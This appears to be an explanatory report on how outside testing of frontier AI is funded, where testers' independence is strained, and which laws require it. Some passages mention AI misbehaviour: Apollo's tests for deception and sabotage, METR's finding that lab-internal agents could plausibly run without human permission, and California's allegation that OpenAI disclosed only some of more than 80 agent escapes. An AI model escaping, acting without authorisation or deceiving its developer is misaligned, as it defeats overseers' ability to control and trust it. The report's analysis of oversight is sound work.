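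Some of these companies do allow the older kind of outside testing. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its 2026 tests of Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, Apollo looked for deception and sabotage and compared the model with earlier versions. Such tests help people decide whether to use a particular model, but they provide much less information about what happens inside Meta while it trains the next one.

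Companies can also withdraw access they have given voluntarily. In September 2025 OpenAI presented its work with the British government institute as an example of how governments and industry could improve security together. A year later, it was reportedly unwilling to give the same institute access to its new models.

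## Who pays for outside testing, and can the testers stay independent?

Donors pay for much of the best-known outside testing for catastrophic risk. AI developers and business customers pay for a larger industry that checks whether AI products are accurate, secure and fair. Some leading testers refuse developers' money, but they still depend on developers for access to models, computing power and information.

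### The trade in checking AI products

A bank that wants AI to summarise contracts needs to know how often the summaries are wrong. It may also pay someone to check whether a lending model treats applicants of different races alike, or whether a stranger can trick its chatbot into revealing customers' details. None of these checks shows whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus, and the bank has little reason of its own to pay for a test that does.

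Investors have put a lot of money into outside testing. LMArena (2026), which rates AI models using feedback from the people who use them, announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Less than four months after launching the service, it said annualized sales were over $30 million, which is a projection from recent sales and not money already earned. LMArena attributes the demand to intense competition between AI developers, which use its results to improve their products. This explanation comes from a press release, but it would be odd for the company to give it if customers were mostly buying out of fear.

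Vals AI, whose staff grew from eight to about 30 in 2026, announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. There is both a safety market and a commercial market for hacking tests, because a model that can break into a hospital's network endangers the public and is also an ordinary business problem for anyone who sells or uses software.

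Funding rounds are weak evidence of current demand, because investors are buying a share of possible future profits. Sales and staff numbers are better evidence. The British government tried to measure these in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which estimated that 524 firms in the United Kingdom supplied AI assurance (checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy) and contributed about £1 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in it. The rest included businesses for which assurance was a sideline, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of their work counts as assurance.

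The same document said the British market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. That would take growth of about 18% a year for 11 years, and the department that made the forecast was also trying to promote the industry. Forecasts from vendors and market-research firms deserve even more caution. A vendor gains if investors believe its market will be huge, and "AI assurance" can be stretched to include compliance advice, monitoring software or general computer security. None of these totals measures spending on testing frontier models for catastrophic risk.

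### Who pays to test for catastrophe

METR is the clearest example of testing that donors pay for. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, CNBC reports.

That comparison probably overstates the growth, because a commitment may cover several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, out of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. That single commitment was larger than all the contributions METR reported for 2024. Even so, the increase is large. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work. The new commitments come to nearly five times the combined amount.

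METR's supporters include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable money, says it spends money on AI safety because the risks are "no longer hypothetical", citing Claude Mythos's ability to break into computer networks. Among those who pay for testing, donors like this have the motives that best fit the idea that fear of catastrophe creates demand for it.

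Donations can also fund work that no single company would commission. A developer has little reason to pay for a study of its rivals, and the rivals would have even less reason to cooperate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large operation of this kind from an active investigation.

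Governments pay for testing by running their own institutes and by buying outside expertise. METR says a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. A government may want information to protect its own networks or prepare for an attack, even if that information doesn't help anyone choose a product.

Developers pay for outside testing to learn about their models and to show others that someone has checked them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluators it is embedding at the company. In the blog post announcing the deal, quoted by CNBC, Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement, but that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". A company that wanted to control its testers would not usually volunteer that view, although Anthropic gives up nothing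 until such funding exists.

### Will insurers make companies test?

Insurers could become a large source of demand for testing, because they have to estimate a risk before they can price it. So far, though, many American insurers have prepared to exclude AI from their coverage.

Most commercial insurers in the United States use standard wording written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* lists three ISO clauses that insurers can add to a general liability policy, which covers claims by outsiders for injury or damage. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising-related claims arising from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only claims such as defamation, and the third concerns harm from a company's products or finished work. The clauses became available in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage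 Fight*.

Insurers do not have to use AI exclusions. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports. In September, a think tank found the market split, with most insurers' policies not mentioning AI, Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked theirs, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Some British insurers, by contrast, are stating explicitly that they cover AI, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports.

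"Silent" cover is insurance that applies to AI only because nobody thought to exclude it. It weakens a business's incentive to test, since a business whose insurer will pay for a chatbot's mistakes has less to gain from finding them first. An exclusion puts the loss back on the business, which makes testing more valuable to it, but nobody requires the business to buy a test, and it may carry on uninsured. The strongest demand for testing would come from insurers that offer separate AI cover and ask for test results before they set the price.

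A few such products exist. In 2025 Armilla began selling insurance through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI errors. Armilla first assesses how well a model works, and the policy can pay out if performance later falls well below that level. The insurer cannot write this policy without the first test, because it compares later performance with that result.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with its own standard, AIUC-1, which sets requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. Businesses can have their agents tested against it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in silent cover. Some people in the industry called such warnings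 overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. AIUC profits if businesses decide they need its products, but Rosanes's account of the market also suggests that silent cover is common.

Some policies already contain exclusions, and insurance that depends on testing is available, but discounts for frontier developers that pass outside assessments are still a proposal. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) suggests four government measures to help build an AI insurance market, which implies that insurers are not building one quickly enough by themselves.

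Most of the AI losses that worry insurers today are far from catastrophic. A solar company is seeking at least $110 million from Google because an AI-generated summary falsely said a state attorney general had sued the company. Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot invented. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after criminals used AI to imitate its staff on a video call. Outside testing might have caught the first two problems, but Arup could not have prevented its loss by testing its own AI.

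Failures are much harder to insure when they hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a year. It would pay $10 million a year on average. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is well under 1%. But if the businesses all use the same model and would all be hit together, there is a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

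One failure could realistically hit many companies at once, since much of the economy uses models from a few developers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a failure that hit thousands of customers together, AI Central reports. To price that risk, an insurer would need to know about the underlying model as well as each customer's chatbot. That might give it a commercial reason to demand frontier testing, but it might also decide that no test is good enough and refuse to sell the cover.

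### The shortage of testers

Even generous funding would not produce experienced testers quickly. Beth Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because it lacked talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. At the time, it had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

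The figures support Barnes. If METR had 50 employees and paid each the advertised maximum of $503,000, salaries would total about $25 million a year. The new commitments would cover nearly three years of those salaries, but not computing or other costs, and most staff presumably earn less than the maximum.

Testers compete for staff with the companies they test. Hashim points out in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that developers have been hiring academics who might otherwise have criticised them from outside. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. The companies can also offer a close view of unreleased systems, which may attract a curious researcher more than the pay does.

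Some test materials are expensive too. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that information about one unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. A test built around 20 such flaws could therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. The tester would also need to replace flaws as software makers found and fixed them.

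Developers control other parts of a tester's capacity. Several testers may have to share one connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on requests, so an organisation with more staff would just reach the cap sooner. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. That is hardly enough time to hire and train a specialist.

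Small testers may also struggle to protect what developers give them. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) reports that someone stole one of METR's access keys and used about $600,000 of computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. Ottenheimer, a security specialist, is openly hostile to METR, but he attributes these details to METR's own disclosure in late August. The lapse gives developers a better argument for limiting testers' access, and it suggests that testers need security staff as well as researchers.

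### What testers have to lose

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual warning about testers who depend on the companies they check. Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen's audit business did not survive the scandal.

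Andersen was famous and had a great deal to lose, but concern for its reputation did not keep it honest. A firm that angers a client can lose that client immediately, while damage to the firm's reputation is uncertain and may come years later. The partner in charge of the account may also lose more from the client leaving than from harm to the firm as a whole.

Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm and had separated from it before the collapse. Its work for Anthropic has a similar structure to Andersen's work for its clients. Anthropic pays Accenture to test safeguards and model behaviour, while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses under a partnership. NPR notes that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. A critical report could upset a partner that another part of the firm relies on for sales, though nothing suggests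 that Accenture has softened a finding.

METR avoids the most direct version of this problem by refusing payment from AI companies. Barnes wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from some individual employees of AI developers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct.

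METR does accept valuable non-cash help. It says developers give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for evaluations and its other research. A New York Times profile, republished by The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, described developers as giving these credits in exchange for help with testing. According to Ottenheimer, OpenAI donated roughly $400,000 in credits for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He adds that OpenAI commented on the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", and that the report's writers incorporated the feedback.

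Free use of a model tempts a tester less than a salary does, because the tester needs it to do the work and cannot spend it like money. METR still acknowledges that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

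Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave independent testers who miss obvious problems. Disclosing connections helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

Access is the hardest thing for a tester to replace. A tester that loses a donor may find another, but only OpenAI can provide OpenAI's unreleased models. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, the companies therefore have "all the bargaining power". Suppose a tester expects to examine a company's next five models. If it publishes a harsh report on the first, it risks losing the chance to find problems in the other four. It may soften the report for reasons that seem responsible, even if no one has offered it money or threatened it.

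Developers can reduce this pressure by giving up control over publication. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has done this for METR's latest embedded work, except for narrow categories of confidential information, but testers in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

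The best evidence that payment rules change what auditors report comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The state already required many plants to have yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the customer. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the others under the old one.

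Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient auditor or refuse to pay a strict one. Independent engineers also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the small particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to let plants pass.

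Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on plants under the new one. Their skills were the same in both groups, so this is strong evidence that the incentives mattered. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

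The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Central payment alone might not produce the full effect. The repeat measurements may have been essential, since without them an auditor could take the fixed fee and invent the readings.

The reform would be harder to copy in AI testing. A particulate limit is a number, and an engineer can check it by measuring the same chimney again with the same instrument. But two careful testers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and the developer may have changed the model before the second one tests it. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants, which gave them a reason to cut pollution when auditors reported honestly. Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors, but it would make little sense to assign a biology specialist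 to assess a model's hacking ability.

Some of the design would still transfer. A central body could choose among the few qualified testers in each subject, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the model. That would let outsiders tell honest disagreement from a pattern of lenient results.

### Ways to pay

The table compares how the main funding models would influence a tester who wants to keep working.

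| Who pays | What the tester has reason to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer being tested | Keep the developer satisfied | The developer can replace a strict tester |
| A pooled fund or levy | Satisfy the fund | Developers may influence the fund |
| Government | Serve officials' priorities | Officials may want national companies to succeed, and budgets change |
| Donors | Study what donors consider important | Donors may prefer alarming results or stop giving |
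| Business customers and insurers | Answer the buyer's own questions | The buyer may ignore harm to everyone else |

The arrangement in the first row creates the most direct conflict of interest, and Andersen and the old system in Gujarat show how serious that conflict can be. But the arrangement can start quickly, because a developer can pay immediately and already has the access that the tester needs. Anthropic gave urgency as its reason for paying Accenture.

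Koivula and Tlaie's proposal in Tech Policy Press is the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion would contribute about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would contribute $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would switch to assessing a different company after a set period, and could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere with their work.

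This would break the link between a particular report and a particular fee, which was the worst feature of Gujarat's old system. But the plan suggests that the developers' own industry body should start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, companies could stop paying when they disliked the assessors' findings. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Rotation would also need more testers than the field has now, and each new tester would spend part of its time learning how the company works.

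After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit. The act also created a board to inspect the auditors, funded by a levy on those companies. Companies still pay their own auditors, so American financial auditing relies on inspecting auditors rather than removing the original conflict of interest.

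Government testers do not need developers' money, but a government can have reasons to welcome a mild report, such as wanting its country's companies to beat foreign rivals. By contrast, a charity that funds METR because it fears catastrophe might lose interest if METR repeatedly found little to fear. METR's conclusion that agents could not hide a large unauthorised operation is some evidence that it will publish reassuring findings, but the same assessment warned that the danger would soon grow.

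Outside testing may be safer with a mixture of payers than with a single one. If donors pay for METR, a government pays for its own institute and customers pay for commercial tests, no single payer can silence all the testers. The testers could still share a weakness if they all rely on the same developer's permission, or if its staff become afraid to talk to them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

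On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after investigating a suspected leak.

OpenAI had begun looking for the source of a September news article about Astra, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The September article described a design that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected the three fired researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

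Security staff called the researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their chats with the outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate, simultaneous meetings and fired them.

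Korbak, METR's main contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies doing so. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

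In a statement published on 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI did not specify in the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, what information they mishandled or what else they did.

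The public evidence does not show who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but security-minded people also use them routinely, and in this case they may have erased the record that would have cleared the researchers. OpenAI has an interest in protecting a design that rivals could copy, but outside evaluators need to know about that design too, because they cannot judge how well a company monitors its models without knowing whether the models' reasoning is readable.

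Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company did not cut ties, and named METR as one of its four embedded assessors the following month. Wang feared that the remaining staff would not dare to tell evaluators what was happening inside the company, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

That fear could persist even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff have seen no public explanation of which conversations were not allowed. Clearer rules would help. When Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-like access in October, it told staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including the design of its models. An Anthropic engineer can therefore tell in advance that those topics are off limits, while an OpenAI engineer who wants to tell an assessor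 about a problem may have to guess whether that is allowed.

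## Which governments require outside testing?

No government yet requires every frontier developer to have outsiders test its models. The European Union comes closest. Through its code of practice, it asks developers to use independent evaluators, and since August 2026 its regulators have had the power to test models themselves. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Britain and the US federal government rely on developers to give them access voluntarily.

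### Four kinds of legal duty

A duty to test requires someone to examine the model itself, such as by checking whether it can help make a weapon. A duty to be audited requires an outsider to check whether the company followed certain rules, so a company with a dangerous model can still pass if the rules are weak. A duty to disclose only requires the company to state whether it used outsiders, and it can lawfully answer that it used none. A duty to admit a regulator lets officials run tests themselves or choose who does.

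Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, but NPR could still report that autumn that no law required third-party evaluation. This is because the Illinois audits have not started, and they will check a company's compliance rather than its models.

The table covers the main Western laws and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress.

| Measure | Who it covers | What an outsider must check | Start | Maximum penalty |
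|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Under the code, the model's systemic risks, with two exceptions | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nothing, but developers must disclose outsiders' role | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
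| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Whether the developer obeys the law's rules on safety frameworks and reports | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want official recognition | Nothing, because hiring one is optional | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of recognition |
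| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Nothing new, because it regulates the auditors | January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | One year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day |
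| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | One year after the first verifier gets a licence | $1 million per violation per day |

All the American measures that cover developers define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties in the state laws also depend on revenue, so a laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt from those duties. The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well, but it sets a minimum revenue, so the same laboratory would also be exempt from its audits.

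### The European code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it lets them do so internally. The voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show compliance another way.

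Under the code's safety chapter, signatories add independent external evaluations to their own tests. The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. The company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that could increase the risk. The exception mostly applies to smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, since a company's new flagship normally scores higher than the last one.

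The second exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With only a few dozen testing organisations in the world, developers could plausibly rely on this exception often. The exception keeps a shortage of testers from blocking every release, but a developer might also fail to find an evaluator because it offers unattractive terms.

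The code also asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards. This could reveal problems that a short test before launch missed.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission its own power to evaluate models, independent of the code. Its AI Office may use this power to check whether a model complies when the company's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

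A company that refuses access risks a fine, so the Commission has much more leverage than a tester working under a private contract. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

### What Illinois adds to California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. With each new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

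New York's RAISE Act originally went further, with third-party review of each developer's safety plan as one of its four aims, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, follows California more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

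Illinois used the same template but added a compulsory audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

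The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking or copying. The auditor then reports on whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

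Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay a release if the model can attack a defended network without help. The auditor can check whether staff ran the test and acted on the result, but the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether the threshold was sensible. A company with modest promises could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The ban on tying the auditor's pay to the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to go easy on the developer. It is unclear whether a "financial interest" includes a consulting contract with another part of the auditor's firm.

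According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Those sums are small for a company with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which might worry more about bad publicity from a critical audit.

### California's lawsuit and the definition of an incident

All three state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the term is narrower than it sounds. In Illinois, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody might fit neither category. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the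 Illinois definitions closely match those of California and New York.

This gap matters for California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company disclosed only 27 of more than 80 escapes by its agents. No court has ruled on the claim.

If the figures are right, the state learned of most of the cases by investigating, not from OpenAI's public disclosures. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had reported every incident that met the legal definition might have found nothing wrong.

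### How an outside body would gain and lose official status

California has enacted a voluntary version of Fathom's proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the FRONTIER Act contains a compulsory one.

California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts and are free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates.

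The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Grounds to consider include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The theft of METR's access key suggests why cybersecurity is included, although the law doesn't mention the theft.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that met the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which gives developers some reason to commission an audit. Official recognition of IVOs could also help companies in Illinois choose an auditor, since Illinois requires auditors to be competent but does not license them.

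AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029 anyone who wants to sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California must first join a public register. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a general test of a model's hacking ability would probably not count.

Lawmakers weakened one of AB 1405's independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. This makes it easier to recruit auditors in a field where developers pay far more, but an auditor can still hope that a favorable report will lead to a job.

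The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a fuller process, which would work as follows:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes licensing rules within 180 days of enactment.
2. An applicant submits a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors and how it will keep up with new technology. It must also disclose its funding.
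3. The Under Secretary grants a licence if the applicant has shown that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
4. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO's report must describe any important limits on that access.
5. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time.
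6. The developer responds within 14 days, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether the response is adequate.

If an IVO reported on 1 March, for example, the developer would have to reply by 15 March and the IVO would give its opinion by 22 March. The developer would have to publish a redacted report by 31 March. The Under Secretary would receive the original on 1 March, so the developer could not persuade the IVO to soften it before officials saw it.

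An IVO would lose its licence if it became dependent on the industry, failed to follow its plan or used obsolete methods. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That would give it a strong reason to report doubts, partly offsetting its wish to keep a client. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check the findings. Similar repeat measurements were part of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

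But the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need "clear and convincing" evidence. Without some protection, a nonprofit with 50 employees could hardly accept the risk of a billion-dollar claim. The drawback is that a merely careless IVO would owe no damages, so the threat of losing its licence would have to keep it careful.

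### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The bill would require large developers to get a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, including for models they use only internally. This second check is much more demanding and comes closer to addressing what people worried about catastrophe would want to know.

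Its standard is that safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would refuse that gamble. An IVO would also have to estimate benefits, which safety testers don't usually do.

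An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on the basis of new findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

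The same section would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. That would protect developers from improvised orders, which may make the bill more attractive to them.

The bill would weaken state rules in exchange for stronger federal ones. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that place new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they mainly regulate auditors, but a court might have to decide.

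States would keep their powers over consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and their own purchases of AI. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's.

The ban on state rules has no delayed start date, but developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules before the federal ones took effect. The IVO assessments would start even later, because officials would first have to write the licensing rules and approve an applicant. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call, but the July bill sets no end date.

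Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with two more members from each party. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in its September record. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

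### Governments as testers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can spend public money and draw on officials with secret clearance, but no statute gives it the right to see a company's model. When OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly declined to submit new models in September 2026, the institute had no legal power to make them. The government has promised since 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but has not introduced a frontier AI bill.

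The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, also depends on agreements with developers. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have put CAISI in charge of licensing IVOs, according to Trahan's summary of the draft. The July bill gives that job to the new Under Secretary instead.

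Mollenkamp reports that President Trump signed an executive order shortly before the June draft appeared, setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Developers do not have to take part, and a later president can revoke the order.

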